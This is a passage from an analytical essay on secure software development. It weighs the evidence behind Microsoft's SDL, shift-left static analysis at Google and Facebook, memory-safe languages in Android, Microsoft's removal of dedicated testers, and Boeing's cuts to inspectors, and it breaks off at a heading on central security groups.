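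The counts fell in every row, but the two Windows rows are hard to reconcile. If both count bulletins, 15 of the 24 for Windows Server 2003 came in the last six weeks of its first year. The first-year figures may instead count vulnerabilities, several of which can share one bulletin. Howard told Microsoft (2005) that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year, close to the 61% fall from 62 to 24. The periods also changed between publications. In their paper, Lipner and Howard used 24 months for SQL Server and 18 for Exchange without explaining the choice, which can matter when the counts are this small.

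Microsoft also had to re-rate the old bulletins because its severity ratings had changed since Windows 2000 came out. Critics objected that the company had measured the two products differently. Microsoft replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had applied the same rules to both. That answers the complaint, but employees with an interest in the result still made the judgements.

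A before-and-after count can show that outsiders reported fewer serious problems, but not how many they would have reported without the SDL, because Microsoft did not build a comparable product in the old way at the same time. The number of reports also depends on how hard people look for flaws. The real improvement was larger than the counts suggest if researchers paid more attention to Microsoft after Code Red, and smaller if they kept concentrating on Windows 2000 because more customers used it.

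The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons each follow one product over time, which removes many differences between products. But people had already found and reported some of each product's flaws before the service pack, so reports might have fallen because the flaws that were easy to find ran out. Microsoft also acted after an unusually bad period, and bad periods tend to be followed by better ones anyway. Its bulletins for all products fell from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004, but this total includes products that had been through security pushes, so it doesn't show what would have happened without them.

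The counts also can't separate the effects of the SDL's parts, because Microsoft introduced many of them together. The high ranking for threat modelling was the SWI team's opinion. Lipner and Howard pointed out that bug counts understate its value, since much of its benefit comes from stopping developers from creating bugs. That may well be true, but it also means the part of the process its designers valued most was the hardest to test.

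Lipner and Howard cautioned that conclusive claims were "premature", but they ended their paper by concluding that Microsoft's experience indicated the SDL was effective. Their earlier caution fits the evidence better than that conclusion does.

Later results strengthened the case. SQL Server 2005, one of the first products to go through the whole SDL, had 91% fewer reported vulnerabilities than SQL Server 2000, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and Windows Vista had 45% fewer than Windows XP. These are still before-and-after counts, and critics continued to dispute whether the SDL had made Microsoft's software more secure at release. Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics* included a call for the company to reveal more about how well the process was working.

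David Litchfield of NGS Software, an outside researcher, compared Microsoft's database with Oracle's. In remarks quoted in Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006), he credited the SDL for SQL Server's low flaw count and said that Oracle, which seemed to him to have no such process, was "making the same basic mistakes". The comparison includes a company without the SDL, but the two companies differed in many other ways. Litchfield also dated the low count from 2002, two years before the SDL became mandatory, so some of the credit may belong to Microsoft's earlier security push.

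Dan Kaminsky ran fuzzing tests on several versions of Microsoft Office. Lipner reports in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that the tests found 126 exploitable vulnerabilities in Office 2003 and 7 potential ones in Office 2010. Because one researcher tested each version, the comparison doesn't depend on how hard outsiders were looking for flaws. But it favors the SDL, which had developers fuzz their own code and so remove the kind of flaw that fuzzing finds. Kaminsky's results are good evidence that developers had learned to catch that type of flaw, but much weaker evidence about mistakes in design.

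### What Lipner concluded after fifteen years

About fifteen years after the SDL became mandatory, Lipner wrote that it was "all about the developers". He thought developers want to do the right thing, and that a security process fails if it ignores how they build software. The product group does the work and the SDL team advises. He had come to trust tools more than training, because "people forget – code doesn't". New kinds of vulnerability were a sign that the tools or the process needed updating.

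In *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software* (2019), Lipner attributed the SDL's success largely to a central team that focused on enabling developers rather than measuring compliance, and to developers who accepted that security mattered. But Microsoft did measure compliance. By 2010 the SDL required product teams to use tools to record whether they had followed it, and the chief executive had mandated the process from the start. Developers may have accepted the central team's help more readily because they could not refuse the work.

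Lipner advised his eventual successor to be strict about what went into the SDL. Microsoft had more than 30,000 people in development roles, so a new task that took each of them one hour would use about fifteen person-years in total. He wanted the central team to be sure that a task made a difference before asking developers to do it.

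## Shift-left security and the load on ordinary developers

Lipner's figure of fifteen person-years was for a task that each developer did only once. Under DevSecOps, automated checks run on every change a developer makes, and each warning takes someone a few minutes to handle. The scanners are easy to install, but getting developers to act on the warnings has proved much harder, and several large companies failed at it before they succeeded.

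### One code change on its way to release

Most DevSecOps pipelines include static analysis, dependency checks and secret detection. Microsoft's developers were already using static analysis under the SDL. Dependency checks compare a program's outside components with public lists of known vulnerabilities. Secret detection searches for passwords and access keys left in the code, where anyone who can read the code could use them.

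Suppose a developer at a social network writes a form for adding a friend to a group. She uses an outside library to display the friend's picture, and while testing she pastes in a database password and forgets to remove it. She also builds part of the address to which the form sends its data from text that an outsider can supply. An attacker can therefore redirect the form to the page that deletes accounts, so a user who tries to add a friend deletes her own account instead. Facebook's engineers built an analyser called Zoncolan to catch this sort of flaw by tracing data from places that outsiders control to places where it could do harm.

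Arrangements vary between companies, but the change might pass through these checks (the last two rows follow Facebook's practice with Zoncolan):

| Stage | Check | Who gets the alert | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change leaves her computer | Secret detection | The developer | The developer, unless the company blocks the upload |
| Build | Compiler errors | The developer | Nobody, since the program won't build until she changes the code |
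| Code review | Dependency check, static analysis | The developer and the colleague reviewing her change | The reviewer, who can withhold approval |
| Code review, for alarms that need an expert | Static analysis | A security engineer on call | The security engineer, who can block the change |
| After the change joins the main code | Scan of the whole codebase | Security engineers | Security engineers choose what to report, and the product team fixes it |

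Where Facebook's Zoncolan sends an alarm depends on how often alarms of that type are right. It posts the most reliable types in the code review, with an explanation of how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Less certain alarms go to the engineer on call, and the rest wait in a list for security reviewers. By 2019 only about a third of Zoncolan's categories ran at code review. Facebook had its specialists check the doubtful alarms so that developers didn't have to.

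Even a correct alert can be awkward for the developer to deal with. Deleting the password from the code isn't enough, because the version history still contains it, so whoever runs the database has to issue a new one. Updating the picture library may break something else, or the vulnerability may be in a function that the form never calls. She needs to know a fair amount about security to tell which.

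### The cost of a late fix

Advocates of shifting left usually justify this extra work by saying that a flaw costs far more to fix late than early. The best-known evidence is a curve that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981, using data from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. On that curve, the cost of a fix in a large project rises about a hundredfold before the software reaches the customer. His curve for small projects is flatter.

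In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the citations for the claim that delayed issues are harder to resolve, and found that nearly all of them led back to Boehm's book or his related work. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources as studies of the effect, but only one used real project data, and several were fictitious examples. In most cases the original data was no longer available.

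They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had timed their work and recorded when each defect entered the product and when someone removed it. These are the median minutes per fix:

| Stage at which the team fixed the defect | Mistake in the requirements | Mistake in the code |
|---|---|---|
| First review after the mistake | 13 | 10 |
| Group inspection of the code | 13 | 10 |
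| Testing of single components | 10 | 12 |
| Testing of components together | 33 | 14 |
| Testing of the whole system | 24 | 13 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, because fix times varied so much within each stage. The study's only significant difference was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to fix in the requirements review and 24 during component testing, a threefold rise and far less than a hundredfold one.

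The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six people and a median length of two months, so Boehm's flatter curve is the fairer comparison for many of them. All of them used the Team Software Process, in which developers use a checklist to review their own work before anyone else sees it. Two of the study's authors worked for the institute that promotes this process. Menzies and colleagues accept that late fixes may still be expensive on large or badly run projects.

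For security, the most important limit of the records is that they stop at delivery. After that, the cost of a fix depends on how the software reaches its users. Facebook can replace faulty code on its own servers several times a day, but it has to wait for phone owners to install a new version of an app. Some phones can't get a fix at all. When Google repaired a critical flaw in Android in November 2026, 43.6% of active devices ran versions too old to receive the repair, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026). So there is a good economic case for catching a vulnerability before release. The cost of the fix is a weaker reason to catch it while the code is being written instead of in testing a week later.

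### The same analyser at a different time

A better argument for early warnings is that developers act on them. Facebook's analyser Infer, which finds crash-causing bugs and other faults, first ran nightly over the company's whole Android codebase. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team thought fewer than 20% were false alarms. The team then ran Infer on each change at code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported.

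Facebook's developers gave two explanations. During code review, developers already have the code in mind, whereas a report about something else forces them to switch problems. A warning at review also reaches the person who just made the mistake, while a nightly list may go to someone who has never worked on that code.

The two trials did not report the same bugs, though. The nightly run covered old code, while at review Infer reported only problems that the change had introduced. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey in which Google's developers judged 74% of the issues they met while compiling new code to be real problems, but only 21% of those in code already in use. Testing and review had probably caught the worst mistakes in the older code. Some of Facebook's jump from nearly zero to 70% may therefore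 come from better warnings rather than better timing.

Google's own history suggests that timing isn't enough. Its engineers tried three times to get developers to use FindBugs, a free analyser for the Java language:

1. In 2006 they ran it every night and put the results on a central web page. It found hundreds of bugs, but developers seldom visited the page.
2. They then sorted the results by hand and filed bug reports. During a company-wide effort in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed reports on 1,746, but developers fixed only 640.
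3. Finally they posted warnings in code review, much as Facebook later did. Developers lost confidence because of the false alarms. They could also set their own filters, so colleagues on the same project saw different warnings. Google dropped the arrangement in 2011.

In Google's later system, a check can stop a program from compiling only if it never flags correct code, it finds real errors and not matters of style, and those errors are easy to fix. Before switching on such a check, the team that wrote it fixes every existing case of the error in the company's code and sends the fixes to the code's owners for approval. When Google surveyed developers who had received these fixes, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% objected.

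Checks with less certain results appear at code review, where up to 10% of the warnings are allowed to be false alarms. Developers and reviewers can click "Not useful" on any warning to file a complaint with the check's owners. If the rate of those clicks passes 10%, the central team switches the check off until its owners improve it. By January 2018 reviewers were asking for a fix more than 5,000 times a day, compared with 250 "Not useful" clicks a day.

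### What a false alarm costs

A scanner's *precision* is the share of its alarms that point to real bugs. If judging an alarm takes t hours and the precision is P, developers spend t/P hours judging alarms for each real bug they find, not counting the time to fix it.

Suppose developers submit 10,000 changes a year and 1% of them contain a vulnerability. A scanner flags 80% of the vulnerable changes and 5% of the sound ones, which sounds respectable. It raises 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so its precision is 80/575, or about 14%. At 15 minutes an alarm, developers spend 144 hours, or 1.8 hours for each real bug. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

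| Case | Precision | Hours spent on alarms | Hours per real bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 14% | 144 | 1.8 |
| Scanner flags only 1% of sound changes | 45% | 45 | 0.6 |
| Only 0.1% of changes are vulnerable | 1.6% | 127 | 15.9 |

In the last row, the scanner performs as well as before, but developers introduce fewer vulnerabilities, so finding each remaining one takes nearly nine times as much effort. Deming's rule for inspecting parts, that a check is worth running when it costs less than the damage it prevents, applies here too. None of the three scanners would be worth running if early detection saved only the few extra minutes it takes to fix a vulnerability in testing rather than at review, but they are worth running if the vulnerabilities would otherwise have reached users.

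If developers spend 15 minutes on each alarm, Google's 10% limit means they spend about 17 minutes for each useful one. The limit applies to "effective false positives", which Sadowski and colleagues define as warnings on which the developer took no positive action, even if the bug was real and the developer didn't understand the warning. This is a sensible way to keep developers' trust, and one confusing message improved a lot after its writers saw how many people rejected it. But the limit can also exclude checks for rare and serious flaws, which tend to raise many false alarms. Facebook tolerates more false alarms where the flaw threatens security or privacy, and its specialists examine many of them.

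AI tools that write code add to the load, because a developer who submits more changes gets more alarms. Suppose that developers in the first example use these tools to double their output to 20,000 changes, and that the AI-written code halves the rate of vulnerabilities. The scanner still catches 80 real bugs a year, but it raises 1,075 alarms instead of 575, and developers spend 269 hours on them instead of 144. If AI-written code had more vulnerabilities, a larger share of the alarms would be correct, but there would be even more of them. Developers may also take longer to judge each alarm if they have only skimmed the AI-written code. Facebook's developers said warnings at review worked because they had the code in mind.

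### Duties without time or training

The people who built the tools at Google and Facebook worked at companies that could afford teams to tune the warnings. In interviews with researchers, developers elsewhere described the same obstacles, and some that no tool can remove.

Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). All of the developers thought that using the tools was beneficial, but the researchers found that false alarms and the way the tools presented their warnings discouraged use.

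*Security in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Assal and Chiasson, 2018) reports interviews with industry developers about what their teams did for security. Some teams would have had to restructure and reassign tasks to follow the recommended practices, which people typically thought was too much to ask. Company culture, security knowledge, outside pressure and the experience of a security incident also affected what teams did. *Motivations and Amotivations for Software Security* (Assal and Chiasson, 2018), another interview study, found better attitudes to security among developers whose motivation was their own than among those responding to outside pressure. This fits Google's experience, where managers generally don't require engineers to use the analysers, but it fits Microsoft's less well, since Gates and Ballmer both used their authority to get security work started.

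For *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company*, a University of South Florida project, researchers took jobs inside software companies as developers and security analysts and kept field notes, so they did not have to rely only on what people chose to tell them in interviews. They found that managers often valued developers' productivity over their ability to build secure software, that developers had no security training, and that small organisations had no standard way of doing the work. Adding a scanner to the pipeline fixes none of these problems. It gives developers more alerts to clear before a deadline, and if managers reward clearing alerts, developers may do little else to improve security.

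These studies are all small. They are good evidence of why developers neglect security work, but they can't show how common each reason is or how much safer software would become if companies removed it. More recently, *Software security in practice* (Assal, Morkonda and colleagues, 2025) still described secure development as a challenge for developers despite the resources and tools available.

### Removing the hazard

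The alternative is for a central team to make the mistake impossible, or at least difficult, so that developers need neither the warning nor the expertise to judge it. When Facebook's engineers planned Zoncolan, they went through the company's past serious security bugs and asked how an analyser could have caught each one. The programming language or a safer framework now prevented most of these bugs, so they could concentrate on the rest. One such framework lets developers build web pages that are free of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a program in a page that other people open.

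Android provides the largest set of figures on this approach. Google wrote much of the system in C and C++, which leave programmers responsible for managing memory correctly. Their mistakes include buffer overflows like the one Code Red exploited. In 2019 Google began moving new work towards memory-safe languages, including Rust. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, and a Rust program normally stops if it tries to write past the end of a block of memory. Developers have to learn Rust, but they don't need to know how attackers exploit overflows.

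Google (2024) reported that memory-safety bugs fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in six years. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, put the share below 20% for 2025. The number of memory-safety bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024). These figures imply that Android had about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and about 115 in 2024. More thorough searching could explain the rise, but either way, the safer language reduced memory-safety bugs without any visible reduction in other kinds.

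Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compared the density of bugs. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. People have had many more years to search the older code, and a rate based on a single bug could easily be several times too low. But even if the Rust rate were ten times higher, the C and C++ rate would still be about 500 times as high.

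Vander Stoep also reported that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. He compared only changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. But teams choose which parts to write in Rust, and they may have started with the easier ones. If the figures hold up, safe languages, unlike scanners, save developers some time.

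Specialists still had work to do. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where developers can do things the compiler would normally forbid, for example to control hardware. The one potential vulnerability, a buffer overflow, got past the developers, but Google caught it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, the component that hands out blocks of memory, had been designed with protected gaps that turned the overflow into a crash. In response, Google wrote new training on unsafe code.

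Adopting a safe language also does not fix code that developers wrote earlier. The critical flaw that Google fixed in November 2026 was a buffer overflow in a C++ file that makes preview images for photos and videos. Cybernews noted that the file's copyright notice dates from 2017, two years before the move to safer languages began to show in Android's figures.

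## What happened when separate testers and inspectors were removed

Google and Facebook gave developers more checking to do but kept their security specialists. Microsoft went further with ordinary testing. In 2014 it abolished the job of dedicated test engineer and made developers test their own code. The change worked much better for one of its cloud services than for Windows. A few years later Boeing tried to let mechanics approve more of their own work, and the regulator stopped it.

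### The dedicated test engineer

A software development engineer in test (SDET) was a programmer who wrote tests instead of products. Microsoft probably created the role in the 1990s, according to *How Big Tech does Quality Assurance (QA)* (Orosz, 2023). SDETs had their own career ladder, which led to posts such as test architect and test manager. Orosz worked as a developer in Microsoft's Skype division, and in 2012 his team had twelve developers and six SDETs. He describes this two-to-one ratio as common at the company until about 2014.

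The ratio of developers to testers varied, though, from nearly one to one in some Microsoft groups to two or three to one in others, according to a 2008 Microsoft blog post. On another Microsoft blog, a test manager whose team had 1.5 developers per tester recalled having about seven per tester at Amazon, where whole features went untested. A third Microsoft employee had seen good products from teams with ten developers per tester and horrible ones from teams with equal numbers.

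On Orosz's team, a developer who finished a feature handed it to an SDET, who usually found a problem and returned the feature the next day. The developer fixed the problem and handed the feature back, and the SDET often found another. Developers resented the unplanned work, and the two groups came to feel like separate teams with different goals.

Some developers also left testing to the SDETs. Several who had come from the games industry thought SDETs should write even the *unit tests*, which each check one small piece of code. Orosz disagreed, because only someone who knows the code well can write them easily. He thinks the argument would never have started without a test team, since developers would have had no one else to ask.

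Many developers considered SDET work less challenging than their own, and SDETs knew they could improve their prospects by becoming developers. The SDETs working with Orosz had spent months on a system for testing the whole product. When experienced developers joined, the team had it running within two weeks. He saw this as an argument against separate teams. It may also show how low status harms a specialism, because good programmers avoid the work and the slow results then seem to justify the low opinion. His account is one developer's memory, and an SDET might describe it differently.

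### One role, and thousands of layoffs

In early 2014 Orosz joined a Skype team that released a new version every day and could not wait a day or two for a tester to look at each feature. The team officially had six developers and three SDETs, but its managers had quietly started treating all nine as developers. The former SDETs still mostly tested, often sitting with a developer, and pointed out unusual cases that Orosz had not considered. The team therefore kept their testing skills after it stopped handing features off to them.

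Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted the same for cloud software generally. In July 2014 he told Bloomberg that it made more sense for developers to test and fix their code than to have a separate team do it, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in Scrum Inc.'s *Agile Means Get Rid of Test Teams!* A week later Microsoft announced 18,000 job cuts, about 12,500 of them related to the phone business it had bought from Nokia (Fortune, 2014). In the Windows division, the people losing their jobs were "primarily dedicated testers", according to unnamed sources in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Operating Systems Group reportedly affected "immediately" by layoffs*. The remaining SDETs became software engineers.

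The effect of the merger is hard to isolate. While Microsoft was changing who did the testing, it was also cutting the number of people who could do it and preparing to update Windows far more often. It reorganised its central security group in the same year. Any of these changes could have lowered quality.

Early verdicts differed, and neither side had good evidence. Scrum Inc., a consultancy whose founder had advised Microsoft's developer-tools group, claimed that bugs there had fallen 90% because the group "got rid of test teams". But it published the claim around the time of the layoffs, when at least one large product in that group still had separate testers. Business Insider's *One of Satya Nadella's key changes at Microsoft could be backfiring* repeated a complaint that Microsoft's products now felt unfinished because the company had made the change too fast.

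### The Team Services rewrite

Visual Studio Team Services, the product that still had testers, was an online service that software teams used to store code, plan work and release programs. About 430 people built it, and they released a new version every three weeks. *How we approach testing VSTS to enable continuous delivery* (2017), by Brian Harry, the Microsoft vice president in charge, describes how they changed their testing.

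Testers had written tens of thousands of automated tests over eight years. Many of the tests operated the finished product through its screens, as a user would, and a small cosmetic change could break them. Testers had added five-second pauses throughout these tests to give screens time to settle. Buck Hodges, the service's director of engineering, said in a talk covered by Bekker (2017), in *Live! 360*, that a full run took two days in September 2014. Staff then spent hours working out which failures were real, and days or weeks repairing tests that a legitimate change had broken.

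Microsoft merged the developers and testers and had them replace all the old tests. The new ones came in four levels:

| Level | What the test needs | When it ran in mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Only the code under test | On every proposed change |
| L1 | The code and a database | On every proposed change |
| L2 | An installed copy of the service, with stand-ins for parts such as the login system | Repeatedly throughout the day |
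| L3 | The live service | No settled schedule, and few tests existed |

Most faults should show up at L0 or L1, where tests run quickly and a failure points to a small piece of code. Tests at the higher levels catch faults that appear only when the parts work together.

The rewrite took more than two years, and in June 2017 Harry estimated that it was about 95% complete. In some three-week cycles it made up most of a feature team's work. Harry said he would hate to even try to calculate the total cost, and that after 18 months he had begun pressing his staff about when it would end. By mid-2017 the team was running a set of about 45,300 tests about 450 times each working day.

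The team also had to deal with *flaky* tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others although the code is the same. Developers who meet many of these start to ignore failures, including real ones. Staff had once closed such cases as "pass on re-run". The new system handled flaky L2 tests as follows:

1. It takes the latest version of the code that has passed its tests and runs the tests again, around the clock.
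2. If a test now fails, the system treats it as flaky, because it passed earlier on the same code.
3. The system switches the test off and files a bug report.
4. Once someone has resolved the bug, the system switches the test back on.

Over the first few cycles, the team resolved 170 of these reports in an average of 3.75 days, which reduced the risk that switching tests off would leave much of the product unchecked. A small share of the reports came from faults in the service itself, such as errors that occur only when two operations finish in an unexpected order. Google's rule for unpopular warnings works similarly.

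These figures, all from the team, show that testing became faster and more frequent. Harry wrote that quality was improving too, but he published no count of faults that reached customers. The 45,300 new tests can't be compared with the tens of thousands of old ones, since each new test covers less. The figures also don't show how much the merger contributed. Testers could have written smaller tests without becoming developers, but Harry argued for merging because developers who never wrote tests had little reason to write code that was easy to test.

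### The Windows update that deleted files

With Windows 10, Microsoft began releasing large updates twice a year. It moved basic testing to developers but kept central teams to test the whole system, according to its *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018). No laboratory could reproduce 16 million combinations of hardware and drivers, so Microsoft also relied on *telemetry*, the data that devices send back automatically. Volunteers called Windows Insiders tried early versions and reported problems.

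The October 2018 Windows update deleted some users' files. Windows lets users move a standard folder, such as Documents, to another drive. The old folder stays behind with any files the user did not move. After the previous update, users complained about empty duplicate folders, so developers added code to remove them. Together with another change, that code deleted old folders that still had files in them.

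Microsoft stopped releasing the Windows 10 October 2018 Update after two days because some users lost data. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) put the data loss at one installation in 10,000. Insiders had reported the fault months earlier, according to bit-tech's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update fixed, Microsoft claims*, but Fortune (2018) reported that nobody had flagged it because it seemed to affect only a few users. Microsoft then let Insiders rate the severity of the problems they reported.

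Severity matters because a rare fault never attracts many reports. A fault that strikes one installation in 10,000 would affect about ten people among 100,000 volunteers, but on all 700 million Windows 10 devices it would delete the files of about 70,000 users. A test team probably wouldn't have found it by chance either, since 50 ordinary machines would have had about a 0.5% chance of showing it. A tester who thought to check what happened to files in an old folder could have found it in one attempt. The Insiders did find it, and the failure was in judging their reports, when somebody had to recognise that ten reports of lost files matter more than a thousand about an ugly icon.

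Critics saw a wider failure in Microsoft's testing. The Register's *Memo to Microsoft* (2018) called for the company to bring back dedicated testers, raise their prestige and slow down. It noted that the October version had skipped the last of three Insider stages, and argued that enthusiasts could not replace professionals. Jerry Berg, a former SDET, makes a similar case in gHacks' *Former Microsoft Employee explains why bugs in Windows updates increased*. Testers once ran Windows on many kinds of real machine and analysed faults to give developers the information they needed to fix them. Microsoft then moved most of the work to simulated machines and relied on telemetry, which Berg says misses most bugs. He left the company after Windows 8.1, so his knowledge of the newer methods may be second-hand.

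Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica, who had welcomed the 2014 change, blamed Microsoft's development process, in which developers added unfinished work to Windows and fixed it later. He didn't blame the pace of releases, and noted in an article carried by MacSurfer that Google updates its Chrome OS every six weeks. DV Hardware's *Buggy updates* quotes his complaint that Microsoft built the October version on 15 September and released it on 2 October, too soon for a full round of tests.

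Microsoft replied that support calls had fallen for three years while the number of Windows 10 devices grew, and that users had rated the previous update higher than any earlier version of Windows 10. Those figures are some evidence against a general decline. But averages like these barely change when a serious fault affects one user in 10,000, and Microsoft chose which measures to publish. Bright conceded that "data is notably lacking" for the view that updates had become worse.

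### Conditions that let a team do without testers

The two products differed in how much harm a missed fault could do before somebody noticed and undid it:

| | Team Services | Windows 10, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Every three weeks | Twice a year |
| **First users** | Microsoft staff, then a few customers | Insiders, though this version skipped their last stage, then people who asked for the update |
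| **Finding faults** | Detailed telemetry from Microsoft's own servers | Telemetry from users' machines, support calls and volunteers' reports |
| **Reversal** | Switch the feature off | Withdraw the update, with no guarantee of recovering the files |

Team Services developers put new features behind *feature flags*, switches that turn a feature on for chosen customers and off again without a new release. A feature goes first to Microsoft's own staff, then to a few outside customers, and then through a private and a public preview. The on-call engineer is supposed to be working on any serious problem within five minutes during the day and fifteen at night.

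The team had learned the value of these habits from a failure in 2013, when it turned on about two dozen features an hour before a major presentation and the whole service went down. Fixing all the bugs took two weeks. Separate testers were still checking the product then, but they did not prevent the outage. Afterwards the team switched features on one at a time and watched each closely. Harry wrote that his team could not rely on tests in the live service without a staged release.

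Windows had a staged release too, which limited the damage in October 2018 because only people who had clicked "check for updates" received the faulty version. But withdrawing the update did not restore the files it had deleted. Telemetry was also poorly suited to this fault, because a program that deletes a folder as coded may never crash. Early users can replace testers when their problems show up in the data and the company can repair the damage.

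### Boeing's inspectors

Boeing planned to remove thousands of checks from its assembly lines, even though the first sign of a fault in a badly assembled airliner may be a fatal accident. Dominic Gates (2019) reported in *Boeing revamps quality control* that the company would cut about 450 inspector positions that year and perhaps as many the next, from just over 3,000 around Seattle. Inspectors had signed off each of the tens of thousands of jobs in building an aircraft. Under the plan, mechanics would verify much of their own work, and inspectors would check perhaps one part in 100 or 1,000.

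Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, the vice president behind the plan, had worked for Ford and Toyota. Like Deming, he complained that workers had come to depend on a second person to check their work. Boeing had improved some of the work before reducing the checks. On the 787, a mechanic now slid an electronic ribbon between the wing and the body to measure the gaps at 120 bolts, and the tool recorded the results. Inspectors checked every aircraft until the data showed few defects.

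Gonzalez-Beltran also argued that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective", but this is a weaker argument for removing them than it sounds. If mechanics leave 100 defects in a job and inspectors find 87, 13 get through. Without inspectors, the mechanics would have to cut their own defects by 87% to match that. Boeing's 2018 figures showed an average fall in defects of 20% across its aircraft. Jobs with new tools may have improved far more, and Boeing said it would drop checks only where the work was stable, but the average offers little support for dropping thousands of them.

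Inspectors doubted even the 20% figure. Several told a union meeting that managers had pressed them to have defects fixed without recording them, which would lower the defect count without improving the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had recently confirmed that employees in a wiring shop had reworked finished parts without recording it. Gonzalez-Beltran called such cases isolated.

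The Hill's *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors* reports that the FAA had not yet approved Boeing's plan. The machinists' union said Boeing had already removed about 3,200 of 14,300 inspections on each 737 MAX between 2017 and 2019. Tully's *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union* (2024) reports that the union sent the FAA four complaints covering ten cases in late 2020. In May 2021 the FAA found violations in all ten and said Boeing had "inappropriately assigned inspection authority to manufacturing personnel" without the right training or certification. The union, which had jobs at stake, says the FAA effectively ordered Boeing to restore the checks. By January 2024 the company had about 3,600 inspectors, 20% above its peak before the pandemic.

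### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel tore off a Boeing 737-9 at about 14,830 feet, shortly after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening for an emergency exit that the airline does not need. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*.

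Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that hold the door plug in place. Workers had opened the plug during assembly without recording it. Only certain technicians were supposed to open or close such plugs, and none of them was at work when others closed it. Because there was no record, no quality inspector checked the closed plug, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. The plug gradually moved upwards over 154 flights before it came off, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*.

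The NTSB traced the missing bolts and paperwork to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor, according to Flying's *NTSB Determines Probable Cause of Door Plug Accident*. The NTSB did not blame the plan to cut inspectors in either finding. The timing also makes a direct link less likely, because Boeing had largely abandoned that plan by 2021 and had since hired more inspectors.

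The accident exposed a different weakness in the inspection system. An inspector would check the plug only if production workers recorded that they had opened it. Without that record, there was no reminder to refit the bolts and no inspection to catch that they were missing. Adding inspectors who relied on the same records would not have helped.

The same pressure to keep production moving could have led managers to cut inspections and workers to skip paperwork, but the NTSB's stated causes do not include this. After the accident, Boeing's finance chief admitted that for years the company had "prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory over getting it done right" (quoted in *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production*, 2024). The pressure also reached people who could still withhold approval. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety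 Violations* (2025) reports the FAA's finding that a Boeing employee had pushed a colleague who did checks on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX on schedule, although the colleague had judged that it did not meet the standards.

### What testers and inspectors kept

A source told Business Insider that some Microsoft testers still tested whole products or cloud services, while developers took over testing individual features. Bing still had people who tried it out as ordinary users would. Many other testers lost their separate career ladder and their say over releases. In Microsoft's *Not a tester any more*, one former tester reported having "zero tests, zero sign-off" and called the experience awesome. The new job was to build telemetry tools, including a program that fixed some live faults in under a minute. Harry acknowledged that the company also lost the expertise of separate testers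 and a clear measure of how much it spent on testing.

Boeing's inspectors recovered much of what they had lost, because federal rules require qualified people to inspect aircraft and the union could complain to a regulator with power over Boeing. Even so, a Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) memo found that some Boeing staff who made parts could still inspect their own work. The testers Microsoft laid off from Windows had no regulator to complain to.

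## What central security groups kept

Companies that made developers responsible for everyday security work usually kept a central security group as well. Since 2008 a survey, the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), has recorded what these groups do. Assessors interview companies about their security programmes and note which activities on a fixed list each one carries out. The latest edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), covers 111 organisations. They employ about 223,700 developers, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec*.

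Black Duck sells security testing tools, so it gains when companies decide that they are doing too little. It presents BSIMM as a description of what companies do, and the survey does not test whether any activity makes software safer. Firms that took part more than once had raised their scores by an average of 11.1 points by 2019, according to Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019), but a higher score only means that a firm does more of the listed activities. The survey also can't show whether a company could manage without a central group, because assessors turn away firms with nobody in charge of software security, as Gary McGraw, who helped create BSIMM, explains in Dark Reading's *BSIMM Shows Secure Software Development Making Inroads*.

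### One specialist for about 75 developers

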